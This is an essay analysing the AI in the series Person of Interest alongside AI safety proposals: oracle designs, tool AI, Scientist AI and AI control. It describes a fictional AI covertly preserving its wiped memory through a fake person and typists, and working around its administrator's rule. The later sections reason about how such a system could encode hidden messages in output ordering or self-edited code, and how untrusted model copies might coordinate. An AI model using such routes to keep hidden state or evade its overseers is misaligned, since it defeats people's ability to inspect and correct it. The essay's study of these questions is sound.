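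In either case, no one could have corrected the mistake from the number alone. A man's nine digits would be the same whether he was about to kill people, about to be killed, or the target of a cartel that would bring down an airliner to silence him. Each situation requires a different response.

The ISA's response might even have prevented the crash. If its assassin had quietly killed Owen early in the flight, the cartel would have had no reason to destroy the plane, and one person would have died instead of 130. Mark wonders whether the Machine calculated that the ISA might stop the crash but that someone else would have to save Owen. If so, the Machine expressed a preference about how to solve the problem by choosing who should solve it, without having to explain itself.

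It may also have wanted Reese back. The A.V. Club's review suggests that the Machine understood that he needed to save strangers whose faces he could see. Neither Reese nor Finch can tell from a changed flight and a seat number how much each motive mattered.

### An answer without reasons

Viewers of "4C" know more than Finch does because they can see the Machine's display. It shows a 94.5% probability of a "mass casualty event", a less than 1% chance that the situation will resolve itself, and a more than 26% chance that Reese will die. Reese has to discover the danger for himself.

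The Machine could have reported much more without becoming a general surveillance tool. A probability, given as a whole-number percentage, would add fewer than seven bits to the message. One more bit could identify the person as victim or perpetrator, and two could distinguish four broad kinds of event. With these roughly ten extra bits, the Machine could have warned both Reese and the ISA that Owen was a probable victim in an attack with many casualties. Officials still could not have looked up a person of their choice.

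Finch might reply that a percentage would tempt officials to treat the Machine's forecast as a verdict. This worry is reasonable because people sometimes defer to a precise figure they cannot evaluate. But the ISA already kills people based on a Social Security number alone, so adding a probability such as 60% seems unlikely to make its agents less careful and might make some of them hesitate.

The lack of reasons also makes it hard to tell whether a number was right. In the first episode, Finch says that his information is incomplete but "never wrong". Reese can often test this claim because he tends to see the crime begin before he stops it, as when he heard Hansen order a murder. But when an ISA team shoots a suspected terrorist before he acts, no attack follows whether the number was right or wrong. The agency could kill innocent people for years and take the absence of attacks as proof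 of success.

A stated reason would help because someone could check parts of it. If the Machine reported that a man had bought explosives on Tuesday, an analyst could look for the purchase. With only a number, the analyst has no such claim to check. A number is also easy to fake because the reports do not reveal where it came from. A corrupt official could add a personal enemy's number and send a team to kill that person.

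### Safer oracles

*Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), by the AI researchers Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke, proposes two oracle designs meant to be safe even if the oracle's goals are bad. They were concerned that an oracle with goals could write answers that manipulate its readers, which might help it gain influence or escape.

Their *low-bandwidth oracle* has to choose its answer from a short list. For example, its users might name ten companies and ask which one's shares will rise the most. The answer contains only 3.3 bits of information. Before asking, the users can consider what would happen if the oracle gave the worst of the ten answers, and remove any they could not accept. The oracle works in separate episodes and optimizes only its reward for the current one, so it gains nothing by using an answer to influence later episodes.

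The number-only rule resembles this design but leaves out its main safeguard, because nobody checks in advance what would happen if a team of killers received each of the billion possible Social Security numbers. A number of about thirty bits leaves very little room for an argument, but it still gives the Machine a very large choice of outputs. The Machine's goal also extends beyond sending a number, since it is meant to save lives over many years.

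The other design, the *counterfactual oracle*, deals with predictions that change what they predict. The Machine constantly makes such predictions. It foresees Wheeler's murder, for example, but Reese prevents it and the forecast then looks false. If Finch rewarded the Machine for forecasts that came true, it would do best by sending the numbers of people Reese would fail to save. If he rewarded it for crimes that did not happen, it could do well by sending the numbers of people who were never in danger.

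Armstrong and O'Rorke's solution is to hide some answers at random. Suppose that a device erases each answer with probability ε before anyone can read it. The oracle receives a score for accuracy only when this happens, and receives nothing when people read the answer. Its expected reward is therefore

ε × (expected accuracy if nobody reads the answer).

The formula does not include what people do after reading an answer, so the oracle cannot increase its reward by influencing them. Its best policy is to predict what would happen if nobody received a warning. This is the right prediction for preventing murders, because when people do read it, they can stop the crime.

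Finch's unread answers would be people's numbers, so with ε at 1% he would have to ignore one in every hundred people he could have tried to save, and wait to see whether they died. He might accept this if it protected humanity from a hostile AI, but it would be a strange policy for a man whose conscience led him to hire Reese. He had missed an earlier chance to test the Machine without giving up any rescues, because nobody read the irrelevant numbers before Ingram added the Contingency. He could have kept a sealed copy of each day's list and compared the forecasts with later crime reports to measure the Machine's accuracy, but he had the Machine delete the lists instead.

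### Tools that explain themselves

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could be a tool instead of an agent. He compared it to Google Maps, which finds a good route but does not drive the car. A *tool AI* would calculate which action best served some purpose and present the result in a usable form, including the likely consequences and the alternatives. The user would decide whether to act on it.

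The Machine in its original form meets only half of this description, because it leaves the action to people but omits the explanation that Karnofsky considered part of the tool. A version of Google Maps built on Finch's principle would give the driver the name of a town without explaining why she should go there. The Machine can therefore be less of a tool than it looks. People who cannot evaluate a recommendation can only ignore it or obey it, and Finch tells Reese from the beginning that the numbers are never wrong.

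Another objection applies even to tools that explain themselves. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) argues that tools tend to lose out to agents for two reasons. An agent is more useful because it can act without waiting for a person to approve each step. It can also become better at thinking, because it can choose which data to collect, which calculations to run and what to learn next. Someone who wants the best possible predictions therefore has a reason to give the system more freedom.

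The series follows this argument quite closely. Control wants more than numbers, the government eventually replaces the Machine with a more compliant AI, and Finch's own team needs direct help when that AI starts hunting them. These pressures are plausible, though this is fiction and the writers needed the Machine to do more as the story grew. AI companies have moved in a similar direction, from chatbots that answer questions to agents that write and run software.

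Branwen's second point weakens the case for calling the Machine an oracle. To predict a murder, the Machine has to decide which of millions of people to watch and which of their conversations to connect. Finch limited what it can report, but it still pursues a goal and makes plans. In "4C" it finds another way to get a message to Reese, and it has evidently considered how he will respond.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues have proposed removing the goal instead. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a *Scientist AI* designed to understand the world without any goal of changing it. Its two main parts would be a world model, which would generate theories that might explain the data, and an inference system, which would use those theories to answer questions. Since several theories might fit the same data, the system would give its answers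 as probabilities. Bengio founded a non-profit organisation, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea.

Bengio and his colleagues also suggested using a Scientist AI as a guardrail for other systems. Before an AI agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and the guardrail would block the action if the probability was too high. The Machine's 94.5% is the kind of estimate such a system would produce. But a Scientist AI would only report the figure to whoever asked, while the Machine withholds it and changes Reese's travel plans.

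It is uncertain whether anyone can build a highly capable system with no goals, particularly if Branwen is right that choosing what to investigate makes a system more intelligent. There is also a risk that people will supply the missing agency by repeatedly asking a Scientist AI which action would best achieve some aim and carrying out each answer. The user and the AI would then together act as an agent.

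A Scientist AI would solve the part of the problem that matters less to Finch. It would have no motive of its own for choosing one number over another, a danger that remains when the Machine can report only nine digits. But it would answer questions from anyone with access, and Control already has a fugitive she would want it to find.

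## Relevant and irrelevant numbers

For more than four years after the Machine went online, nobody received its warnings about ordinary murders. Finch had taught it to pass on a number only if a planned crime threatened national security. Numbers connected to all other premeditated violence, such as a contract killing or a man's plan to murder his wife, went on the irrelevant list, which the Machine deleted every night at midnight.

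Finch explains the rule to Reese in the first episode, defining relevant events as those that would cause "massive loss of life", according to the transcript in Person of Interest Wiki's *Pilot*. This is slightly different from a threat to national security. Murdering a president would threaten the nation but kill only one person, while burning down a crowded hotel for the insurance would kill many people without threatening the nation. The two definitions usually cover the same crimes, but they give different answers in the case that changes Finch's mind.

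The Person of Interest Wiki dates the rule to 2006 and says that Finch immediately, though briefly, regretted it. He more likely regretted the nightly wipe, which he installed the same year and tried to undo within moments.

### Why Finch drew the line there

The government had commissioned a counter-terrorism system, and Finch kept to that purpose. MetaFilter's *The Contingency* recounts a flashback to June 2002 in which he reminds Ingram that they built the Machine specifically to spot terrorists before they could act. Ingram discovers the irrelevant list in 2007 and is horrified that they have ignored so many people in danger. According to All The Tropes' *Person of Interest/Recap/S01/E02*, Finch replies that he built the Machine to save "everybody" rather than "somebody".

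Secrecy probably mattered too. Finch tells Reese that the public wanted protection but did not want to know how it worked. Agencies that handle terrorism leads are used to receiving them without a source. But warnings about every planned murder would have to go to police departments across the country, and detectives would soon ask who was sending them.

The Machine has to foresee a domestic murder before it can discard the murder as irrelevant, so the rule limits its purpose but not its abilities. In Bostrom's terms, the rule is closer to "domesticity" than to "stunting", since it gives a very capable system a modest job. The rule would therefore do little to protect anyone from a Machine with hostile aims, because it wouldn't reduce the Machine's knowledge.

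### One murder every 18 hours

Finch tells Reese that someone is murdered in New York every 18 hours, which is about 487 murders a year. The Machine could not have foreseen all of them, because Finch excludes crimes committed in the heat of the moment. He says only that "so many" are planned days or weeks ahead, so the shares in this table are invented. The last column compares the result with the nearly 3,000 deaths in the 11 September attacks.

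| Share of murders planned in advance | Foreseeable murders a year | Years to equal the deaths of 11 September |
|---|---|---|
| All | 487 | 6 |
| Half | 243 | 12 |
| A quarter | 122 | 24 |

These figures cover one city, while the Machine watches the whole country. At Finch's rate, New York had about 2,100 murders between February 2005, when the Machine went online, and July 2009, when Ingram added the Contingency. If half were planned, the Machine predicted more than a thousand murders and deleted the predictions. Finch could still be right to prioritize terrorism, because a nuclear or biological attack might kill far more people than the September 11 attacks did, but the number of deaths he chose to ignore was substantial even compared with the September 11 toll.

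In "Zero Day" (season 2, episode 21), the Decima virus has cut off the numbers for ten days, and the wiki attributes a rise in New York's premeditated murders to this. That would suggest that Finch and Reese had been preventing a noticeable share of them. However, the city usually has only about 13 murders in ten days, so a few extra could be chance. Some of the rise may also have come from the team's earlier success. According to Gizmodo's *On Person of Interest, we confront the tragedy of AI life*, Finch's team had helped put the crime boss Elias in prison, which left the city's underworld to Russian gangsters who killed even more people.

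### Ingram's case and Finch's

In flashbacks across the first two seasons, Ingram and Finch argue for three years over several points about the irrelevant list.

| Point in dispute | Ingram | Finch |
|---|---|---|
| Who matters | Everyone is relevant to someone | The greater good comes before any one person |
| What rescuers can achieve | They can save some people | People die every day, and nobody can save them all |
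| Who may choose | Anyone who knows of a murder should try to stop it | He and Ingram should not play God |
| Whether to build a back door | They need one in case the government misuses the Machine | A back door could compromise the Machine |

Ingram's best-known line, "Everyone is relevant to someone", comes in "No Good Deed" (season 1, episode 22), on the day before the handover in 2009. When Finch mentions the lives the Machine has saved, Ingram replies that it has saved *relevant* lives. He adds that Finch would understand if he had someone in his own life, as MetaFilter's *No Good Deed* recounts. But Finch had been secretly seeing Grace Hendricks, an artist, since 2006. He still defended the rule, even though he already knew what it was like for one person to matter more than millions of strangers.

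The line is also not enough to prove Ingram's point. The victims of a terrorist attack are relevant to someone too, so if Finch had to choose between saving one murder victim and a thousand people on a train, he should save the thousand. Ingram's argument works because Finch rarely faces this choice. The Machine has already foreseen the murder, and acting on that forecast would not stop the Machine from looking for terrorists.

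Finch's reply that nobody can save everyone therefore misses the point, since a lifeguard who cannot reach every swimmer still tries to reach the nearest. The objection to playing God is a little stronger, because a rescuer with more numbers than time has to decide who gets help. But Finch had already made a decision of this kind when he taught the Machine which deaths to ignore. That rule is also hard to reconcile with other things he taught it. In an early lesson, he showed it photographs of a Mafia boss and one of his victims and explained that some acts, including murder, are unforgivable. In the chess lessons, he told it that no person is worth more than another.

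Finch's strongest argument is that a back door could endanger the Machine. By September 2010 Ingram had been using the Contingency for 14 months and had saved five people, or about four a year. If losing the Machine would lead to one more attack as deadly as those of 11 September, then at that rate the back door would cause more deaths than it prevented if it raised the yearly chance of losing the Machine by more than about one in 700. A team that saved one person a week could justify a risk of about one in 60. Finch's caution was therefore easier to justify when Ingram was working alone than after Finch built his own team.

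Finch may also have had a safer way to use the list. He could have had the Machine slip a few of the worst irrelevant cases into FBI reports, as it already did with relevant numbers. This would have needed no back door, although it would have made the secret somewhat harder to keep.

### The Contingency

Ingram first asked for a back door because he feared that the government might misuse the Machine, not to rescue people. Shortly before the handover, he meets Alicia Corwin, his government contact, in a bar and mentions that eight people know about the Machine. Corwin is visibly shocked because she knows of only seven; the eighth is Finch. Her reaction frightens Ingram, who asks Finch what they will do if the government misuses their work. Finch says that they have to trust the Machine. Ingram restarts it alone in the early hours of the next morning and adds the Contingency.

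He soon used it to help other people in danger. Person of Interest Wiki's *One Percent* describes a flashback set ten days before the Machine goes to its new home, when Finch wants to move on to other work. Ingram raises the irrelevant list again, and Finch tells him that they can't play God. Ingram decides to act without him, takes a gun and goes to help Anna Sanders, a victim of domestic abuse. A newspaper cutting on his wall later shows that she survived and that someone left her would-be killer tied up in her living room.

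Finch finds out about the Contingency on 13 September 2010, the day Grace agrees to marry him. He goes to tell Ingram the news, sees him ignore the call, and follows him to an abandoned library. Ingram had bought it and 14 others on Finch's recommendation. MetaFilter's *Zero Day* recounts their quarrel, in which Ingram admits he has saved five people and lost seven, and asks whether Finch could look the next number in the eye and call that person irrelevant. Finch says there is a greater good. He tries to delete the Contingency and fails, so he suspends it and removes Ingram's rights as a secondary administrator. As Finch walks away, Ingram's own number appears on the screen behind him.

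Neither Finch nor Ingram sees the warning. If Finch had waited a few moments longer, Ingram himself would have received it, 13 days before his death. Screen Rant concludes that Ingram could have been saved, which is likely but not certain, since he had lost more people than he had rescued and the killers this time worked for the government.

On 25 September, Finch again visits Ingram, who has left the company and intends to tell a reporter about the Machine the next day. Finch warns him that the government is killing everyone connected with the project. Lawrence Szilard, who ran the Machine's reassembly, has been missing for a month, and all his colleagues have disappeared. Ingram again asks for the irrelevant list, and Finch again refuses.

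Meanwhile, the ISA's Hersh has captured a terrorist called Asif who planned to blow up a ferry with a van full of explosives. On the 26th, Hersh drives him to the terminal in the van, ties his hands to the steering wheel and leaves. According to MetaFilter's *God Mode*, the explosion destroys the ferry just as Ingram walks over to meet Finch. Finch wakes in an emergency ward, watches doctors fail to revive his friend, and overhears two officials report that the problem is over. To keep Grace safe, he lets her believe that he died too.

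That night Finch limps back to the library, turns the Contingency on and asks the Machine whether it knew. It shows him Ingram's number, marked non-relevant. Seconds later, at midnight, it deletes the list.

### Ingram, Peck and other hard cases

The Machine classed Ingram as non-relevant, although the bombing of a ferry is plainly relevant by the definition that Finch later gives Reese. The timing may partly explain this, because Ingram's number first appeared 13 days earlier, when the government may have planned only to kill one man. But the Machine had deleted the list 13 times since then. Either it kept putting Ingram back on the list, even after the plan had become a bombing, or the suspended Contingency had kept his number since the day of the quarrel.

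More worryingly, the relevant list may have worked exactly as Finch intended. The Machine may well have given the government Asif's number, and Hersh did stop Asif from carrying out his attack, but Hersh then carried it out himself. Finch's rule was about threats to the nation, and he does not seem to have considered what the Machine should do when the officials receiving its numbers were the threat.

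Moving Ingram to the relevant list would not have saved him, since the government would have received the number of a man it was planning to kill. Only somebody outside the government could have used the warning. Besides domestic murders and gang killings, the irrelevant list therefore covered people the government wanted dead, and it was the only list that could help them.

The clearest example is Henry Peck, a government analyst in the present-day story of "No Good Deed" who has begun to ask where certain intelligence comes from. Someone plants drugs in his flat, his employer fires him, and a team of assassins follows him. The Machine sends his number to Finch as an irrelevant case. Reese rescues Peck, and Finch gives him a passport, plane tickets and money to disappear.

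A MetaFilter contributor infers from the episode that the Machine had learned to value human life above its own interests, since Peck's questions threatened to expose it. This evidence about its motives is encouraging but not conclusive, because Finch also persuaded Peck to stop asking questions, so the rescue also protected the Machine's secret.

Person of Interest Wiki's *Other Numbers* lists Dana Miller, a drug company employee who discovered that the company was faking its reports to the US drug regulator. Her number was irrelevant because the company's plan to silence her threatened one life, but a medicine sold on false evidence could harm thousands. Relevance appears to depend on how many people the planned violence endangers, not on the harm it would conceal.

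Jessica Arndt, Reese's former girlfriend, was on the list before Ingram rescued anyone in 2009. Her number came up several times before her husband killed her in December 2010. She was one entry among many on any given day, but someone who kept the old lists would have noticed that she was repeatedly in danger, which is a strong reason to step in early. The midnight deletion erased that pattern. Finch had turned the Contingency back on by the time she died, but he was injured, had not yet met Reese, and could not save her.

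### Who decides what is relevant

In the opening narration of the second and third seasons, quoted in TV Tropes' *Recap / Person of Interest*, Finch says, "The government considers these people irrelevant. We don't." This somewhat understates his own responsibility. The government asked for a way to find terrorists and had little interest in anyone else, but Finch wrote the rule that classed other people as irrelevant and defended it for years. In the first episode he is more candid and calls it his mistake.

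People on the irrelevant list could not appeal, because they did not know it existed. Officials never saw the list, so they could not have asked Finch to reconsider. Ingram could appeal only to Finch, who had the power to dismiss him.

The relevant list was no better in this respect. In "Relevance" (season 2, episode 16), Shaw's partner asks unwelcome questions about their work. According to TV Tropes' *Recap*, he ends up dead and she has to run from her own employers. Someone wrongly listed as a suspected terrorist would have had even less chance to explain himself.

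After the virus freed it in 2013, the Machine began to set its own categories. The CIA had faked the death of a hacker, Jason Greenfield, and taken him into protective custody. The Machine sent his number to neither Finch nor the government. It labelled him a "necessity" and had Root break him out. It later treated a congressman similarly because Samaritan could not come online without him. The people it labelled still had no way to object, though the Machine may have had better judgement than Finch or the government.

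### How the mistake came to light

The Machine correctly followed a bad rule when it deleted Ingram's number, and a more obedient or more accurate Machine would have done the same. Corrigibility alone could not solve this problem, because the result of each change depended on whether the person giving the instruction was right. The Machine accepted Ingram's Contingency in 2009, Finch's suspension of it in 2010, and Finch's decision to turn it back on two weeks later. The first and third changes saved lives, but the suspension probably led to Ingram's death.

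Finch was slow to see his mistake, partly because the rule destroyed the evidence. Each morning the list was empty, and the people who had died were strangers whose murders he had no particular reason to connect with the Machine. Ingram learned the harm the rule did by secretly looking at the numbers and meeting some of the people. His disobedience gave Finch a chance to correct the mistake, but that chance ended when Finch found out about it.

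Ingram's death changed Finch's mind after Ingram's arguments had failed to. That is understandable in a person, but it is a poor way to correct a system that affects millions of people. The same grief could easily have led Finch to kill. According to the Person of Interest Wiki, later in 2010 he planted a bomb in Corwin's car to avenge Ingram, and the Machine listed him as a perpetrator. It rang a nearby payphone to try to stop him. Finch didn't answer, but he let Corwin go after she persuaded him that others were more directly responsible.

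Even then, Finch corrected only part of the mistake. He adapted the Contingency to send him irrelevant numbers, but the Machine still sorted people the same way and deleted the list at midnight. It apparently stopped only after the team rebuilt it as an open system in 2015, when Root could look up a man's picture and number after he had left.

Finch could have arranged for his constraints to be corrected without a friend having to die first. If Ingram had held administrator's rights that Finch could not revoke, the two would have had to compromise. A monthly count of the murder predictions that the Machine had deleted would have given Finch the relevant fact without revealing anyone's name. Both measures carry risks. For example, a second administrator is another person whom the government could threaten.

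Nolan has hinted that the correction may not have been entirely Ingram's idea. Speaking at Comic-Con before the third season, he said that the Machine's first job was to save relevant lives and that it then "found a way to save irrelevant lives". He added that Ingram describes it as if the Machine wanted him to pull out the irrelevant names, as reported in Gizmodo's *What makes the Machine on Person of Interest a science fiction rarity*. Nolan, who created Ingram, was repeating the character's impression. The plainer explanation is that Ingram wrote a program to show him the list and the Machine ran it.

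If Ingram was right, however, the Machine had taken Finch's lessons about the value of each person more seriously than Finch had. It had also found a person to help it get around a rule that its Admin supported. This would show both that it cared, as Root would say, and that it was prepared to work behind Finch's back, as Finch could reasonably conclude. A Machine with worse values could have used a sympathetic insider in the same way, and Ingram might have felt just as sure that he was doing good.

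Finch's failure to delete the Contingency in September 2010 fits this reading, but the restrictions on changing the Machine after delivery more likely caused it. If the Machine had been determined to keep the list open, it probably would not have let him suspend the list the same day.

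## The nightly erasure of memory

The Machine deleted the irrelevant list every midnight. From August 2006 it also deleted its own memories, along with whatever identity it had formed from them, and started afresh. MetaFilter's *Zero Day* gives the gap as 1.618 seconds, the golden ratio to three decimal places and presumably a private joke of Finch's.

According to the Person of Interest Wiki, only the Machine's core code and the relevant numbers survived each night's erasure. The core probably included some of Finch's lessons, such as the one from the chess afternoon. Each new Machine could therefore predict murders, and may have retained Finch's views on kings and pawns, but it did not remember what it had done the day before.

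The nightly memory wipe is separate from the deletion of the irrelevant list, although the wiki's account of 2006 confuses the two. After Finch turned the Contingency back on, the Machine could send him irrelevant numbers before the list was deleted, but the wipe still erased its memory of sending them.

A reader of Doux Reviews asked how a system with one day's memory could recognise a crime that someone had been planning for weeks. The most likely explanation is that the wipe erased the Machine's own memory but not the archives it reads, such as phone records, government databases and old camera footage. Each morning, it could reread the past month's records. This would resolve the plot problem but seriously weaken the constraint, because the archives would also contain traces of anything the Machine had done.

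### August 2006

The Machine had become attached to Finch. It had saved his life and, according to Gizmodo, arranged for him to meet Grace. Finch had not asked for this help, and it had nothing to do with terrorism. He later tells Root that the Machine had altered its own code to take care of him, "but the world didn't need a person to protect it. It needed a machine."

Finch had some reason to worry. A system that watches everyone but is attached to one man may focus on him and neglect a stranger. The first of the failed prototypes had also rewritten its own code.

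"B.S.O.D.", which opened the final season on 3 May 2016, shows in flashbacks how Finch decides to erase the Machine's memory every night. The Machine reminds him that his father died 25 years earlier and asks him, "What is death?" (quoted in Tell-Tale TV's *Person of Interest Season 5 Episode 1 Review*, 2016). Finch tells Ingram that the Machine's growing intelligence unsettles him, and Ingram replies that he sounds like a true parent.

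Finch then argues, as Eclipse Magazine reports, that a computer that thought 100,000 times faster than the cleverest human would automatically be a potential threat. He adds that people would be foolish to think they could control it once it had surpassed them, and that it could drive them to extinction if it ever came to see them as a threat.

Ingram thinks the wipe is cruel, because "memories make us who we are". He also makes the practical objection that if somebody is going to build such an AI anyway, it might as well be Finch. SpoilerTV's reviewer thought this was perhaps the only new point in a familiar debate. TV Tropes' *Recap / Person Of Interest S 05 E 01* notes that Ingram had in effect predicted Samaritan.

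Finch takes his doubts to Grace, describing the Machine as though it were a person, and she tells him to follow his heart. He goes back to writing the code. The Machine tells him it has noticed and types its objections on the screen. It asks how it will learn from its mistakes, how it will continue to grow, and "How will I remember you?" Finch answers that it is a machine, not a human. At midnight the code runs, and he immediately begs the Machine to say something. It says hello and asks whether he is its Admin.

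The SpoilerTV reviewer was struck that the Machine did not try to overwrite the code. It knew the erasure was coming, and it had already shown that it could change its own program. It objected openly to the person entitled to instruct it and then accepted his answer. This is probably the clearest example of corrigibility in the series. By midnight the Machine had forgotten the exchange, so it could not learn from its own good conduct.

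Finch also should have given a better answer to the Machine's question about mistakes. If the Machine cannot remember an error, someone else has to find it and correct the core code. Finch could do this while the Machine was in his office, but he intended to give it away.

### Ernest Thornhill

The audience first learns of the wipe in "Zero Day", which begins on 30 April 2013. The Machine has sent no numbers for ten days when it rings a payphone and sends Finch to Ernest Thornhill, the owner of a data-entry company who has been buying up the city's payphone franchises. Finch cannot get through the company's firewall, so he and Reese visit the office, Finch as an IT worker and Reese as a visitor with an appointment. Thornhill is away, and his employees are typing pages of gibberish from dot-matrix printouts. As far as Finch can tell, they are only moving data from one computer to another.

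Thornhill turns out to have no past. He appeared about six months earlier, opened a bank account with one penny, and turned it into $20 million. When a hired car comes to bring him from the airport, Decima destroys it with a drone. Reese pulls up to the wreck and finds an injured driver and no passenger.

Carter learns that none of the employees has ever met Thornhill. Finch discovers that the only photograph of Thornhill is a composite of three others, and that his last email came from a park where the cameras show nobody. Finch then recognises an algorithm he wrote. The Machine has invented Thornhill, although Finch thought he had made it too unimaginative to do so. He guesses that it needed a human identity to meet the residency rules for owning a payphone.

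Finch works out the purpose of the typing only when he returns to the office with Root. The gibberish is the Machine's encrypted memory. The Machine prints the pages before midnight, and the employees type them back in the next day. Root calls the office an external hard drive made of people and paper, and Finch has to explain why the Machine needs one.

A Doux Reviews reader traced the name to Roger Thornhill, the hero of Hitchcock's *North by Northwest*, whose enemies mistake him for a spy who does not exist. The number is more revealing than the name, because Finch had left the Machine a way to report people in danger and the Machine used it to report itself.

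The typists could have saved only a small part of what the Machine knew. Another reader calculated that retyping one terabyte in a day would take about two million people working around the clock at 300 keystrokes a minute. At that speed, an office of 50 typists working eight hours would enter 7.2 million characters a day, or roughly a dozen novels, which is enough for a diary but far too little for camera footage. The Machine must have decided each evening which conclusions to keep, much like the man in Christopher Nolan's film *Memento* (2000), who cannot form new memories and leaves himself notes and tattoos. The film grew out of a short story by Jonathan Nolan.

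The dates do not fit the explanation reviewers have generally given for this scheme, which links it to Decima's virus. Mark Watches says that the Machine began protecting itself after Kara Stanton, Reese's former CIA partner, released the virus in "Dead Reckoning", and Gizmodo connects the typing with the glitches that followed. CBS broadcast "Dead Reckoning" on 31 January 2013. If the story keeps pace with the broadcasts, as it usually does, Thornhill had a bank account by about the beginning of November 2012, six months before "Zero Day" and some three months before the virus was released. The typing could have started a little later than the account, once the Machine had turned its penny into money for wages.

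The wipe alone cannot explain the timing either, because the Machine had already been wiped every night for six years. Something in the world had probably changed. Decima had the virus before Stanton released it, and the Machine's job is to notice people preparing an attack. The best explanation is that it saw the attack coming in late 2012 and realised that it could not carry out months of preparation with only one day's memory. Buying payphones and saving memories would then both have been part of its defence.

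The scheme worked badly. Root tells Finch that constantly losing and reloading its memories has all but crippled the Machine's personality. If the typists kept office hours, the Machine regained its memories gradually during the day and had all of them only for a few hours before midnight.

### What forgetting can and cannot prevent

A mind whose memory is erased every night cannot hold a grudge for years or gradually become someone different. It would also struggle to carry out a long-term plan, since an AI that intends to behave well until 2009 and then turn on its makers has to remember the plan in 2009. The erasure makes Finch's tests a little more informative too, because a Machine hiding its aims cannot remember how he tested it last time.

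However, a day may be a long time for the Machine. If it thinks 100,000 times as fast as a human, the speed Finch mentions to Ingram, it would do 274 years' worth of human thinking between one midnight and the next.

Chess, which Finch used to teach the Machine, shows another weakness of the nightly erasure. A strong player who forgot the whole game after every move could still win, because the board shows her nearly everything she needs. Someone would have to tell her only a few details, such as whether the kings and rooks had moved, which affects castling. She could carry out a long attack without remembering that she had begun one, because the best move on each turn would usually be the one that continued it.

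Mathematicians call a problem a *Markov decision process* when the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and choice. Under standard assumptions, a player who can see the whole state always has a best strategy that uses no memory. Memory helps only when part of the state is hidden. The Machine is the best-informed observer in the world, so Finch's wipe would hinder it much less than it would hinder a planner with poor information.

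Suppose that on Monday the Machine invents Thornhill and opens his account. By Tuesday it has forgotten him. But it reads bank records, so it finds an account holding one penny. The owner has no past, and his photograph was made by combining photographs of three other people. Because the Machine has the same code as on Monday and faces the same threat, it would probably recognise its own work and take the next step.

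A Doux Reviews reader asked how an erased mind could know it had memories to look for, and suggested it would reach the same conclusion every day and look in the same place. That seems right for the first few days. Once the office is running, the Machine doesn't have to look, because people come in each morning and type its memories back in.

Time is also on its side. Suppose that each day there is one chance in 1,000 that it thinks of a way to leave itself a lasting record. Between August 2006 and May 2013 it has about 2,450 days to try. The chance that it succeeds at least once is

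1 − 0.999²⁴⁵⁰ ≈ 91%.

The calculation treats the days as independent, which may be wrong for a mind that restarts in the same condition every time. Such a mind might do nothing for years and then act at the first opportunity when its circumstances change, roughly as the Machine did.

The Machine might not even have needed an office. Finch let the relevant numbers through, and if the Machine stored 20 of them and could choose their order, the order alone could encode log₂(20!), or about 61, bits. At one bit per letter, that is enough for a message of about a dozen words. The Machine also repairs and updates its own code, which survives every midnight, so a small change to that code could serve as a permanent note.

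Finch could have closed some of these gaps, but the Machine would still have had a reason to find others. It wants to save people who will be in danger after its memory is erased, and as long as it does, remembering is useful to it. Armstrong and O'Rorke's oracles also work in separate episodes, but they have nothing to gain from what happens in later ones.

### Memory in language models

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which have a similar division between what lasts and what is lost. A model learns during training, when its developer adjusts billions of numerical settings called weights. The weights normally stay fixed after that. In a conversation, the model works from its weights and the text it is given, known as its *context*. A new conversation starts with the same weights and an empty context.

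| | The Machine, 2006–2013 | A chatbot without a memory feature |
|---|---|---|
| What lasts | Core code and relevant numbers | The weights |
| What it loses | The day's memories | The text of the conversation |
| When it starts afresh | At midnight | With each new conversation |
| How many run at once | One | Possibly millions |
| How the past can return | Thornhill's typists | Saved memories and notes |

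Developers chose this arrangement because running one fixed model for everybody is much simpler and cheaper than retraining it after every conversation, not because they feared what a chatbot might become. They have since worked hard to overcome the forgetting, for reasons the Machine gave Finch in 2006. People want an assistant that learns from its mistakes and remembers who they are.

In April 2025, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. The following month, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* (2025) described a navigation guide that Claude Opus 4 had written for itself while playing Pokémon. Programming agents now commonly keep notes in the project they are working on, so that they can read in a new session what they did in the last one and continue. The method is close to Thornhill's, since the model itself stays the same and recovers its past by reading a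 record of it.

The main difference is that developers permit the notes and can usually read them. Thornhill's employees typed encrypted pages for an employer who did not exist. Readable notes may be safer than Finch's wipe, which destroyed any record he could have used to learn what the Machine had been thinking about. But a model could hide a message in innocent-looking text, and an outsider could plant false memories.

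Agents that each start with an empty context can still communicate if they have a shared place to write. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had been sharing messages.

Copies of a model may not need to exchange messages to coordinate. *AI Control*, by Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues (2023), considers having one copy of an untrusted model check another's work, and takes seriously the possibility that the two would settle on the same secret signal without discussing it, because they think alike. After each nightly erasure, the Machine has the same advantage in understanding its self from the day before.

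### Did Finch kill it?

When Finch explains the wipe, Root tells him, "You killed it every night." If she is right, he killed the Machine about 2,450 times. Mark Watches agrees that he basically killed it, and one Doux Reviews reader calls the wipe the everyday murder of his own child. Whether the wipe killed the Machine depends on what makes a mind the same mind from one day to the next.

John Locke gave the classic answer in the second edition of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1694). He held that a person's identity extends back as far as their consciousness of past thoughts and actions. To test the idea, he imagined two consciousnesses that share a body but no memories, one active by day and the other by night, and suggested that they would be two persons, as distinct as Socrates and Plato. By this standard, the Machine that pleaded with Finch ceased to exist at midnight, and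 the Machine that said hello afterward was a new one.

Thomas Reid raised a problem for Locke's view in *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785). A general remembers capturing an enemy flag as a young officer. As an officer he remembered being flogged as a boy, but he has since forgotten it. By Locke's test, the general is the same person as the officer, and the officer is the same person as the boy, but the general is not the same person as the boy. Philosophers who sympathise with Locke usually reply that a chain of overlapping memories is enough to make them the same person. This reply doesn't help the Machine, because the wipe broke its chain every night. Thornhill's typists partly repaired the chain, so on this version of Locke's theory they were unknowingly keeping someone alive.

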